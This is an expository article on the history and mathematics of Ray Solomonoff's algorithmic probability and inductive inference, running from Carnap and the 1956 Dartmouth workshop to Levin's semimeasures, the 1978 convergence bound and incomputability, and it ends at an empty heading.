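# Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of inductive inference and the origin of algorithmic probability

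## How did Solomonoff arrive at the idea, from Dartmouth in 1956 to the papers of 1964?

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) was an American researcher who worked out a general mathematical rule for inductive inference, which means drawing conclusions about unseen cases from observed ones. His rule predicts the next symbols of a sequence. Every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far counts as a possible explanation, and short programs get more weight than long ones. Solomonoff circulated the idea in 1960 and published it in full in 1964. The probability this rule assigns to a string is its algorithmic probability, and the prediction method is now known as Solomonoff induction.

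Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise the probability of a hypothesis when new data come in, but it doesn't specify the probability to start from, called the prior. Solomonoff was trying to fill that gap. To apply the rule, you multiply the prior by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, then rescale so that the results for all the hypotheses add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times. Someone who started out thinking the two cases equally likely should now give the two-headed coin a probability of 8/9, while someone who thought that one coin in a thousand has two heads should give it less than 1%. Both have used the rule correctly. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, treats the search for a valid prior as an old philosophical problem that Solomonoff's results partially resolve.

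His solution needs a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and a fixed table of instructions. One such machine might only turn each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0. A universal Turing machine can run any program it is given as input. If the input is a description of the flipping machine followed by 0110, it prints 1001. The length of a program is the number of bits in that input. A string of ten thousand 1s has a short program, roughly "print 1 ten thousand times", while ten thousand tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of tosses. The length of the shortest program that outputs a given string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea after Solomonoff.

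### Carnap, Shannon and the packing problem

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago from 1946 to 1950, where he took courses from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted to put probability on the same footing as logic. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that he sought a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap thought it absurd that a machine could invent scientific theories, but he believed a mechanical procedure could often calculate this number. Carnap's programme lasted decades and drew a well-known impossibility argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

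Solomonoff briefly describes Carnap's method in *Notes on Scientific Method*. Carnap represented each possible universe as a long string of symbols. With d kinds of symbol and strings of length n, there are d^n possible universes. He then assigned each string a probability. To predict how a string will continue, one divides the probability of the string with its continuation by the probability of the string so far.

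The predictions depend on which probabilities the strings get. There are eight possible strings of three binary symbols, each representing a universe. If each gets 1/8, the chance of another 1 after 11 is 1/2. With longer strings it would still be 1/2 after a million 1s, so the predictor never learns. Another scheme gives 1/4 to each possible number of 1s (none, one, two or three) and splits each share evenly among the strings with that number. The string 111 then gets 1/4 and 110 gets 1/12, so the chance of another 1 after 11 is 3/4. This is better, but the scheme considers only the number of 0s and 1s, not their order. After 0101010101 it gives the next symbol a 1/2 chance of being 1, as it would after any other arrangement of five 0s and five 1s. Solomonoff complained of this limitation in Carnap's first function, which could deal only with the regularities of a Bernoulli sequence, meaning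 repeated independent tosses of a coin that may be biased. Carnap himself regarded the function as a beginning.

Votsis, in *Philosophy of Science and Information*, calls Solomonoff's work a direct result of problems he first met as Carnap's student. Decent evidence for this comes from Gács and Vitányi's (2011) obituary, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, which notes that the 1960 report cites only one work, Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability*. But Carnap had no good way of choosing the probabilities, and Solomonoff got his first hint of one from another source.

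Solomonoff's idea came from Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948. In Shannon's theory, the less likely a message is, the more information it carries. A message with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Solomonoff wondered about reversing this. If you could find the smallest number of bits that will hold a body of data, you could turn that number into a probability. He called this the "information packing problem". It had an obvious flaw, which he describes in a recollection quoted by his widow, Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026). You can pack any data into one bit if you agree in advance that "1" stands for all of it.

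Turing machines offered a way to solve this problem. Once you fix a universal machine, any private code agreed in advance has to be included in the program, where it adds to the length. Solomonoff took some years to use the machines this way. He met Marvin Minsky, later one of the best-known AI researchers, at a conference in 1952, and Minsky and the mathematician John McCarthy introduced him to Turing machines. At the time, he was struck by something more basic, which was that theorems of logic he had found incomprehensible became intuitive when restated as facts about machines.

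### The machine of 1956

In the summer of 1956 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM held the workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Only Solomonoff, Minsky and McCarthy stayed for all of its roughly eight weeks. Solomonoff had sent in an outline of his planned work in March, which opened with the question "What is probability?"

Solomonoff spent the summer of 1956 on a machine that learns to do arithmetic from correctly worked examples. He described it in *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), the report he passed around at the workshop. Each example is a grid of 7 rows and 10 columns, and each square is blank or holds a symbol such as 0, 1, = or ~. A problem is a grid with some squares missing, which the machine has to fill in. In the first five of the report's twenty problems, "=" means that the lower row copies the upper one. In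 the next five, "~" means that the lower row flips every digit.

The machine works with n-grams, which are arrangements of n symbols in fixed relative positions, for instance a 1 directly above another 1. Mark one symbol as the one to predict and you have a rule: if there is a 1 below, put a 1 above. The machine uses a rule only while no example contradicts it. Here are the first worked example and the problem that follows it:

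```
= 1 0 1          = 0 □
  1 0 1            0 1
```

At this point the machine has only single symbols to work with. It tries "every square holds a 0", which fails immediately, as do the same rules for 1 and =. Then it tries pairs, and three rules remain. A square above a 1 holds a 1. A square to the right of a 0 holds a 1. A square diagonally up and to the right of a 0 holds a 1. All three give the correct answer, 1, but only the first has anything to do with copying. The next problem happens to have two 0s side by side, which rules out the other two.

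Solomonoff thought the critical issue in all problem solving was how to make new methods from old ones that had worked. His machine does this by "multiplication", which puts pieces into a layout to make a new n-gram. It keeps one stock of pieces (symbols and small n-grams) and another of layouts, which he called structures, that show where each piece goes. By problem 10 the machine has combined the sign ~ with the pair "0 above 1", side by side, into a rule for flipping the digit next to the sign. In problem 12 the missing square is one place further along and no compact rule fits. So the machine takes the layout that worked before, moves the second position one square to the right, multiplies again, and gets a rule that correctly predicts 0.

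Since there are far too many combinations to treat alike, every piece, layout and rule has a score, its "utility". A new rule has no track record, so the machine guesses its score from the scores of its parts. Call this guess a. If the rule has since applied C times, out of τ missing squares in all, and the guess carries weight W, the score becomes

U = (C + W·a) / (τ + W).

U starts at a and approaches C/τ, the rule's actual record, as τ grows. Solomonoff called the starting value "a priori" four years before he had the theory, and it does behave like a prior, with less influence on U as evidence accumulates.

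Solomonoff did not have a general measure of simplicity. The machine favoured small, compact patterns, but which patterns were easy to build depended on which pieces had been useful so far. As Solomonoff admitted, the machine had "its own idea" of what was simplest. In problem 15 he would have liked it to learn the connection between ~ and flipping, but it found a shortcut using the neighbouring digits and ignored the sign. The machine also did not combine its explanations. When two rules disagreed, it used the one that had applied more often, whereas the later theory adds up the weights of all the programs that fit. It also assumed that every problem had a single right answer, so one mistake in the examples could ruin much of its ability to predict. Solomonoff listed a probabilistic version and a much richer language of patterns as future work, and he was not sure that the existing machine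 could even learn addition without a line showing the carries. In a later note on the manuscript, he mentioned "very" important difficulties with the model, which by 1980 he blamed mostly on how it calculated utility.

### An argument with McCarthy

Solomonoff was the only participant at Dartmouth who concentrated entirely on induction with probabilities, according to Grace Solomonoff's history *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with J. C. Shaw, had by contrast built the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It rearranged symbols towards a known goal and used rules of thumb to keep the search short. This is deduction, in which a conclusion either follows from the axioms or doesn't. Solomonoff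 preferred probabilities partly because, according to his notes, a single bad example could disturb a machine without them "forever", while a probabilistic machine would be mostly unaffected. McCarthy objected that probabilistic methods would make the search grow enormously. The worry was reasonable, since Solomonoff conceded in his own report that his machine searched exhaustively and not very efficiently.

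McCarthy supplied the missing idea, more or less by accident. He argued in a talk that every well-defined mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff asked how this applied to induction, where the problem is to continue a long sequence of symbols describing events in the real world. The next day, McCarthy asked him to imagine wandering around an old house, opening a door, and finding a computer printing out his sequence. The computer reaches the end of the symbols he has and is about to print the next one. McCarthy suggested that Solomonoff would bet on that symbol being right.

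Solomonoff gave this account in a 1997 article, but there is also evidence from the time. Grace Solomonoff found a long note on the idea among his papers for 23 July 1956, with the comment "This idea may, indeed, work."

In the story, a hypothesis is a program, and a prediction is whatever the program prints next. But many programs print the same beginning and then continue differently. After 0101, one program keeps repeating 01 and another prints only 0s. McCarthy gave no way to choose between the computers behind the different doors, and Gács and Vitányi report that the participants did not pursue the question. McCarthy never took up the approach himself. In *Roofs and Boxes*, McCarthy (1998) argued against treating sequence extrapolation as the model problem for AI, on the grounds that intelligence needs knowledge of objects in the world as well as a history of sensations.

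Solomonoff was privately critical of the summer project. He wrote that it "wasn't very suggestive", and among its benefits he listed learning "how poor most thought in this field is". He did influence Minsky, who later said that Solomonoff's symbolic scheme completely replaced his own earlier work on making neural networks learn.

### From grammars to programs

In September 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky spoke at a symposium on information theory at MIT. Solomonoff's report circulated at the same meeting but did not appear in the proceedings, and only a short version was published, in 1957. According to Vitányi's *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory*, Chomsky's talk got Solomonoff thinking again about formal machines in induction.

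A grammar in Chomsky's sense is a finite set of rules that generates a possibly infinite set of sentences. For example, let S stand for a sentence, with two rules: replace S by 01, or replace S by 0S1. These generate 01, 0011, 000111 and so on. Solomonoff attached probabilities to the rules, so that a grammar gives each string a probability instead of only determining whether it is in the language. If each rule in the example has probability 1/2, then 01 has probability 1/2, 0011 has 1/4 and 000111 has 1/8. Grace Solomonoff calls this the breakthrough he needed. Such a grammar is a short formal description that assigns probabilities to data and captures regularities of order that Carnap's function missed. A program for a universal machine is the same sort of description without the restrictions on the rules.

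By then Solomonoff had an employer, Calvin Mooers, who would pay for this work. Mooers ran the Zator Company, a tiny information retrieval firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded mainly by the military. He had liked the Dartmouth report and offered Solomonoff "a program of purely speculative thinking". Solomonoff joined full time in about 1958.

Zator issued *A Preliminary Report on a General Theory of Inductive Inference* in February 1960 and a revised version in November. The report starts from the idea that a sequence is simple, and has a high prior probability, if it has a very brief description. A sequence whose shortest binary description has N digits gets probability 2^-N. This reverses the packing problem, and a general-purpose computer now determines what counts as a description. Solomonoff also proposed that if a sequence has several descriptions, each should add to its probability.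 Gács and Vitányi see a "groping, gradual nature" in the rest of the report, as Solomonoff tries one formula after another. The report does, however, successfully answer the most obvious objection, that the probabilities depend on the choice of computer, with what is now called the invariance theorem.

The full account, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference*, appeared in the journal *Information and Control* in two parts, in March and June 1964. The second part applies the method to tosses of a possibly biased coin, which is in effect Carnap's case, and to strings from a probabilistic grammar, which is in effect Chomsky's. This part contains calculations but no rigorous results, and the theorem that justified the method's predictions came only in 1978.

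### Why it is called Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov published his own definition of complexity by program length in 1965. Working from information theory, he wanted to say how much information a single object contains and what makes an individual string random. Solomonoff used the length of the shortest program only as a step toward a prior, so the definition is easy to miss in his early papers, as Gács and Vitányi remark. Gregory Chaitin, the third inventor, studied how long a program must be to compute a given binary sequence, and wanted to use this to define a patternless sequence. Gács and Vitányi find a proper definition of the complexity at the end of a paper Chaitin published in 1969.

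Solomonoff's report of 1960 leaves little doubt that he was first. Minsky discussed his findings prominently in a symposium report of April 1961. Gács and Vitányi put the start of Kolmogorov's Moscow lectures on the subject at about that time, but Kolmogorov himself said that he reached similar conclusions in 1963–1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work. He described the basic discovery, that the choice of description method changes the complexity by no more than a bounded amount, as one he had made "independently from and simultaneously with R. Solomonoff", which slightly understates Solomonoff's priority.

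The name "Kolmogorov complexity" stuck anyway. Solomonoff worked outside the universities, and his first account was a technical report sent to Air Force contractors. The 1964 papers were hard to follow even for specialists. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's who later rebuilt the theory more rigorously, struggled with their informality. Few people seem to have paid attention to Solomonoff's publications until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968, and by the time anyone could have proposed "Solomonoff complexity", Kolmogorov's name was in general use. In their standard textbook, Ming Li and Vitányi name the complexity after Kolmogorov and the probability distribution after Solomonoff.

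## How does the 1964 theory turn program lengths into probabilities?

The 1960 report's first formula counts only a string's shortest program and is an approximation, according to the report's abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*. The fuller formula adds 2^-n for each n-bit program that prints the string.

The number 2^-n is the chance of writing a given program by accident. Suppose you toss a fair coin over and over, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and feed the results to a universal machine as its program. The first three tosses spell 101 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the first n tosses spell any particular n-bit program with probability 2^-n. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that a machine fed in this way prints something that begins with x:

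P(x) = Σ 2^-|p|

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs matter most. The number of programs also matters, since 32 programs of 11 bits contribute as much as one program of 6 bits. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes from the 1964 paper, Solomonoff gives high prior probability to strings with "short and/or numerous" descriptions.

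The probability that the symbol a comes next after x is P(xa)/P(x). Carnap's method used the same division. Dividing also has the same effect as Bayes' rule, because it excludes programs that printed something other than x and keeps the relative weights of the rest.

Suppose the data so far are 010101, and only three programs print an output that begins this way. (A real universal machine has infinitely many.) A 6-bit program repeats 01 forever, so it prints 0 next. Two 11-bit programs print 1 next. The 6-bit program has weight 1/64, or 32/2048, and the other two have weight 1/2048 each. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 32/34, or about 0.94. A predictor that used only the shortest program would be certain of the 0. If the next bit is 1, the 6-bit program is eliminated and the two 11-bit programs remain, with equal weight.

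### The four models of Part I

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, set out four models of induction, each a way to continue one very long sequence. Three start from a universal machine and differ in how they count its inputs. The first scores a candidate for the next symbol by adding up the descriptions of all the longer sequences that could follow if that symbol came next. Another, the coin-tossing model, uses a machine whose input and output tapes move in only one direction. Solomonoff returned to it in 1978. He also showed that one of the models amounts to Bayes' rule with a prior based on the lengths of the inputs that produce each sequence.

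The fourth model mixes all computable rules for assigning a probability to each possible next symbol, given the sequence so far. One rule might always give 0 a probability of 0.7, while another might give a high probability to a repeat of the previous symbol. *Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 2009) explains the whole theory in this form. A rule R starts with weight 2^-|R|, where |R| is the length of the shortest program for it. Once the data are known, its weight becomes 2^-|R| × S, where S is the probability that the rule gave to the data. The rule that always gives 0 a probability of 0.7 assigns the data 001 a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, so it keeps 14.7% of its starting weight. The prediction is the average of all the rules' predictions, weighted by 2^-|R| × S.

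A result from coding theory connects this model to a sum over programs, even though a program prints definite symbols and a rule only gives probabilities. If a rule gives the data probability S, arithmetic coding can store the data in about -log₂ S bits, from which anyone who has the rule can recover them exactly. For example, if 70% of a thousand symbols are 0s, in no apparent order, the 0.7 rule lets you store them in about 881 bits. A program made of the rule plus this code has about |R| - log₂ S bits, and 2 to the minus that number is 2^-|R| × S, which is the weight of the rule in the mixture. Messy data therefore cause no special difficulty for a theory based on deterministic programs, since the programs can include the unpredictable part as code.

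In 1964 Solomonoff offered what he called strong heuristic arguments, but no proof, that the last three of his four models are equivalent. He thought it likely but not certain that the first is equivalent to them. By 1967, according to an abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he had found all four "effectively equivalent, at varying levels of rigor".

### Coins, constraints and grammars

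Part II applies the models to three problems, and Solomonoff was frank about how exact each solution was. He treated the Bernoulli sequence most rigorously, though still with some approximations. His derivation of 2009 is short. Suppose the data contain n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, and these counts are the only visible regularity. A coin that gives 0 with probability p assigns the data the probability p^n₀ (1 - p)^n₁. Give every value of p the same weight and add up the results. As the values of p get closer together, the sum becomes an integral:

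∫₀¹ p^n₀ (1 - p)^n₁ dp = n₀! n₁! / (n₀ + n₁ + 1)!

Now work out the same quantity for the data with one more 0, and divide:

P(next symbol is 0) = (n₀ + 1) / (n₀ + n₁ + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century by assuming that every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand. After two 1s, it gives another 1 a probability of 3/4, as did the scheme that gave each possible number of 1s an equal share. The rule also behaves sensibly when there are few data. Solomonoff gives the example of someone who has crossed a street twice without being hit by a car. The observed frequency of accidents is zero, but it would be reckless to use that as an estimate of the danger. Laplace's rule gives 1/4, which is far too high but allows for an accident and can be revised after more crossings.

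The agreement with Laplace is reassuring but not very surprising, because the derivation makes his assumption in another form by treating every bias as equally long to describe. On a real machine, "1/2" will usually have a shorter program than "0.7316", so the exact algorithmic probability would favour the fair coin a little.

The calculation also shows how precisely a program should state the bias, p. Stating it to twenty decimal places would make the program longer without improving the fit. After a hundred tosses with fifty 0s, stating p to within about a tenth is enough, and this takes a little over 3 bits. Solomonoff estimated that one model with p stated to the right precision accounts for roughly 80% of the integral's total.

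The second problem is to continue a sequence in which the probability of each symbol depends on the symbols just before it, much as u is likely after q in English. Such a sequence is called a Markov chain, and Solomonoff treated one kind. He was less certain of his approximations here, but thought the properties he discussed were fairly independent of them.

The third problem is to find a phrase-structure grammar, the kind Chomsky introduced, for a given set of strings. Solomonoff called this the least exact of the three. He described his formal solution as "admittedly inadequate" and published it hoping someone would improve it. When he applied it approximately, the results seemed plausible to him.

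Solomonoff's 2009 chapter illustrates the idea with an example from Andreas Stolcke's doctoral thesis. The data are ab, aabb and aaabbb. One grammar lists the three strings. Another has two rules: replace S by ab, or replace S by aSb. Solomonoff measures the length of a grammar by applying the Bernoulli formula, extended to more than two symbols, to the text of its rules. The list takes about 35 bits and the two-rule grammar about 21. The list encodes the data slightly more briefly, in about 6 bits against 7, because it allows no other strings. In total the two-rule grammar is about 12 bits shorter, so it gets more than 5,000 times the weight. It also allows strings that are not in the data, such as aaaabbbb.

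### What happens when the machine changes

All these lengths depend on which universal machine runs the programs. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U can run any program, there is some fixed program t that makes U behave exactly like V, in the way that an emulator lets a modern computer run games written for an old one. If V prints x when you give it p, then U prints x when you give it t followed by p. So for every string x, with K standing for Kolmogorov complexity,

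K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|

A program that translates in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer translator, however long x is. A similar limit applies to probabilities. Putting t in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output. Random coin tosses begin with t with probability 2^-|t|, so P_U(x) is at least 2^-|t| × P_V(x).

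This guarantees little about any one prediction. In the 010101 example, a second machine might need 5 more bits for the program that repeats 01 but still need 11 bits for each of the other two. All three programs would then weigh 1/2048, and the probability that the next bit is 0 would fall from 0.94 to 1/3, although the complexity of the data would rise by only 5 bits. Translators between real programming languages can be much longer than 5 bits, and a 100-bit translator allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10^30.

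You can even build the answer into the machine by designing it to print a sequence of your choice whenever the input begins with 1, and to run the rest of the input as an ordinary program whenever it begins with 0. The machine is still universal, and it gives your sequence a probability of at least 1/2. The information packing problem had the same flaw, because "1" could stand for all of the data.

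Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the order of the choices matters. If you fix two machines first, their complexities per symbol approach each other as you look at longer stretches of a sequence, but if you fix the sequence first, you can choose machines whose complexities differ by any amount. Invariance also doesn't ensure that two machines will eventually make the same predictions, since for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which they never come to agree.

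Solomonoff was cautious about invariance. In the 1960 abstract, he called it "somewhat plausible" that predictions would be largely independent of the machine if the sequence contained enough information. For a long time he considered the remaining dependence a serious flaw and looked for an "objective" machine that would remove it. He recalls that when he thought he had found one, he realised he had no use for it. He argued that nobody can predict without some prior information, and that the choice of machine supplies that information. Someone who knows a subject can use a programming language in which its important concepts have short names, and theories that use those concepts then get more weight.

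Solomonoff compares two doctors, one who diagnoses strictly by the book and one who also draws on years of experience with patients. A lawyer would rather defend the first doctor's decisions in court, but Solomonoff would rather be the second doctor's patient. In the toy example, someone who knew that alternating patterns rarely last in this kind of data would have good reason to prefer the second machine.

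The reply is a reasonable description of how people make good predictions, but a person still has to supply the prior by choosing a machine, so the theory offers less than it seemed to. Sterkenburg reports that many people see this choice as a main challenge for the theory.

### Levin's repair

The formula also had a technical problem: its sum can be infinite. Suppose a 6-bit program prints x, and the machine ignores anything after those 6 bits. If every longer input that begins with those bits also counts as a program, there are two such programs of 7 bits, four of 8 bits, and so on. Each length adds another 1/64, so the sum grows without limit. The total is then not a coin-tossing probability, because it counts the same run of tosses repeatedly.

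One solution is to have each program include a marker for its own end. For example, you could write every bit twice and finish with 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. Then no program is the beginning of another, so a run of coin tosses can begin with at most one program, and the weights add up to no more than 1. The proof of invariance needs something similar, since U must be able to detect where the translator stops and the program for V starts.

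Sterkenburg credits Levin with making the theory precise, which Levin did in 1970 and 1971 using monotone machines. A monotone machine reads its input from left to right and adds to its output without ever erasing anything. It doesn't have to stop, so it suits predicting an endless sequence. An input counts towards P(x) only if no shorter beginning of it already makes the machine print x. The 6-bit program therefore counts once, and its padded versions don't count.

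Some programs still cause a problem because they print part of a sequence and then run forever without printing anything more. If the toy example also includes a 9-bit program that prints only 010101, that program has weight 4/2048, and P(010101) rises to 38/2048. The next bit is then 0 with probability 32/38 and 1 with probability 2/38. The remaining 4/38, about a tenth, is assigned to neither bit. An ordinary probability distribution, or measure, would require P(x0) + P(x1) = P(x). Levin's version requires only P(x0) + P(x1) ≤ P(x), which makes it a semimeasure.

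Solomonoff preferred to rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1, which brings back 32/34 here. In a 2008 abstract, he also reports that the expected total of the missing probability over all the steps of a sequence is at most k ln 2, where k is the complexity of the distribution that generated the data. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, this limit is about 69 over the whole infinite sequence, so the loss at each step must eventually become small on average. Some people have tried to give the missing probability a meaning, for example as the chance that the sequence ends, but Sterkenburg thinks it is mainly a formal necessity.

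The theory has to allow semimeasures, whose probabilities can add up to less than one, because no program can list exactly the rules that always give proper probabilities. It would have to determine which programs never stop producing output. But a program can list all monotone machines, including those that do stop. Each machine, fed with coin tosses, defines a semimeasure that a computer can approximate from below. To approximate the probability of a string x, you run more and more inputs for longer and longer, and add an input's weight once it has produced x. The total never decreases and approaches the true value, although you can't tell how close it is.

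A universal monotone machine can imitate every machine on the list. A random input begins with the code for machine number i with some fixed probability, wᵢ, and from then on the universal machine does what machine i would do. Its algorithmic probability is therefore a mixture,

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …,

where Pᵢ is the semimeasure that machine i defines. Every term is at least zero, so P(x) is at least wᵢPᵢ(x) for each i. This is the property of dominance: the universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any semimeasure on the list gives it. The list includes all the computable distributions.

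Levin's framework also made it possible to prove a version of Solomonoff's informal claim that adding up programs and mixing rules are equivalent. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, and later Sterkenburg, showed that universal machines fed with coin tosses produce exactly the same set of priors as mixtures over all these semimeasures with computable weights. The mixture has to cover the semimeasures, whereas Solomonoff's fourth model covered only the computable distributions. The result also means that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a mixture.

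## How well does the method predict, and why can it not be computed?

In 1978 Solomonoff published the guarantee that his 1964 papers lacked. Suppose a source produces bits according to a computable distribution μ, which gives a probability for each next bit in view of the earlier ones. The source might be a biased coin, or a rule that prints 01 over and over. The predictor has the bits so far and no other information about μ. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true one, square it, and add up the squares over the whole infinite sequence. On average over the sequences the source might produce, the total satisfies

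E Σ (P(1|x) - μ(1|x))² ≤ (k ln 2) / 2

Here x is the sequence so far and k is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the limit is about 0.35k, however many bits there are to predict. Solomonoff calls this property completeness in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*. The method will find any regularity in the data that a program can describe.

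### The proof

The first step is dominance. In the mixture that makes up the universal prior, μ has a weight of about 2^-k, so for every string x

P(x) ≥ 2^-k μ(x)

Rescaling P so that its probabilities add up to 1 can only raise P(x), so the inequality still holds. The word "about" stands for a constant factor that depends on the machine, so *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) gives the final limit only up to an added constant.

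Taking logarithms shows that ln(μ(x)/P(x)) is at most k ln 2 for every string x. Both probabilities are products with one factor for each bit, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. The average of a term, given the bits before it, is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the predicted ones. If the true probability of a 0 is 0.7 and the prediction is 0.5, the relative entropy is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the prediction is exactly right. So the expected relative entropy, added up over all the bits, is at most k ln 2.

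The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, by which the relative entropy for one bit is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. In the example, 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, just under the relative entropy of 0.082. The squared errors therefore add up to at most half of k ln 2. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) give a proof along these lines for blocks of bits in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Solomonoff points out in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that the limit on relative entropy is a stronger theorem than the limit on squared errors.

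### What the limit allows

For a source with k = 100, the total squared error is at most about 34.7. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of predictions off by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,470, even in an infinite sequence. The expected number off by 0.5 or more is at most about 139. But 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. If the source takes a million bits to describe, the limit on predictions off by 0.1 or more rises to about 34.7 million.

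When the source always prints the same sequence, dominance alone implies that the predictor makes at most 100 predictions that give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less. Each such prediction at least halves P(x), which never falls below 2^-100 because μ gives the sequence probability 1.

You can also measure the method's performance by counting wrong guesses. Someone who knows that a coin lands 0 with probability 0.7 will always guess 0 and be wrong about 300,000 times in a million tosses. Leike and Hutter cite a result in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that if the informed guesser makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes only about a constant times √E more. For the coin, √E is about 550.

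The theorem does not show when the errors will end. Solomonoff argued that the squared error must shrink faster than 1/n, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. This describes the long-run trend fairly well, but a large error can still come at any time. For example, a very short program can print a billion 0s and then only 1s. Just before the first 1, the predictor is almost certain that the next symbol will be another 0. Solomonoff's example is a system that answers algebra questions well, but whose errors jump when it suddenly gets questions about linguistics. The theorem allows for this because a source that covers both subjects has a much larger k than one that covers only algebra. Nobody knows k in practice, so nobody can tell how much of the total squared error is still to come.

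The theorem also doesn't cover sources that no program can describe. An example is the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. No program can print this sequence, because no program can determine for every program whether it stops. For the same reason, no program can compute Solomonoff's predictions.

### Programs that may never stop

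Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose a program H could do this. You could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever", so H would be wrong about P.

To find P(x) exactly, you need to know which inputs to the universal machine eventually make it print x. Some will do so quickly, but others will still be running after a year, and you can't tell in general whether they will ever print the rest of x. Solomonoff's example is a loop that starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1, until the result is 4 or less. Starting from 7, this takes 14 steps. When he wrote, people had checked every starting number up to more than sixty million and the loop had always stopped, but nobody had proved that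 it always would.

This rules out the obvious procedure, and an argument that Putnam published against Carnap in 1963 also rules out any cleverer one that would predict equally well.

Putnam showed how to construct a sequence that any given computable predictor will predict badly. Each bit is the one the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. For Laplace's rule, the sequence starts with 0. The rule then gives a 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next bit is 1. After 01 there is a tie, so the next bit is 0. After 010, a 1 has probability 2/5, so the next bit is 1. The sequence is 010101…, a simple alternating pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

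The same construction works for every computable predictor. The resulting sequence is computable too, since a program can produce it by running the predictor. The error is at least 1/2 at every step, so the squared errors add up to at least a quarter of the number of steps. Solomonoff's predictor can give the correct bit of a computable sequence a probability of 1/2 or less only a limited number of times, so it isn't computable, and neither is any other predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences.

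### Approximation without a known error

A longer search can only raise the estimate of P(x). But a prediction is one such probability divided by another, so its estimate can move either way. In the earlier example with data 010101, suppose the 6-bit program is very slow. While the search has found only the two 11-bit programs, the estimated probability of a 1 is 1.00. It drops to 0.06 when the 6-bit program prints its output.

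Leike and Hutter proved that this problem is unavoidable. The predictions are only limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right value. You can stop the program at any time and take its current estimate, but you don't know how long it must run for the estimate to be close. Levin's version has missing probability because some programs stop producing output, and a natural fix is to exclude them. Leike and Hutter found that this makes the predictions harder to compute. For some universal machines, no program can then produce estimates that converge to the right value.

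Solomonoff considered incomputability a desirable feature, because any computable method must have blind spots of the kind Putnam described. He compared approximating algorithmic probability to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With many cities, nobody expects to find the shortest route, but you can measure any two routes and keep the shorter one. Similarly, you can compare two sets of models by their total weight. You can also estimate how well a model will predict by testing it on held-back data. Solomonoff thought a practical system needed only these comparisons and tests.

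This is a good answer to the complaint that an incomputable theory must be useless, but it doesn't show that an approximation keeps the guarantee. Someone has to decide when to stop the search and make a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides this, the whole system is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the rule isn't computable, we can't really carry out the approximation. Solomonoff's best reply is probably that an approximation can be made to fail only on sequences that are very hard to compute. A predictor that considers every short program with a time limit of a year per bit will eventually do well on any sequence that one of those programs can print within the limit. The sequences it fails on take longer to compute, and it is not obvious that anyone needs to predict them.

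### Neth's dilemma

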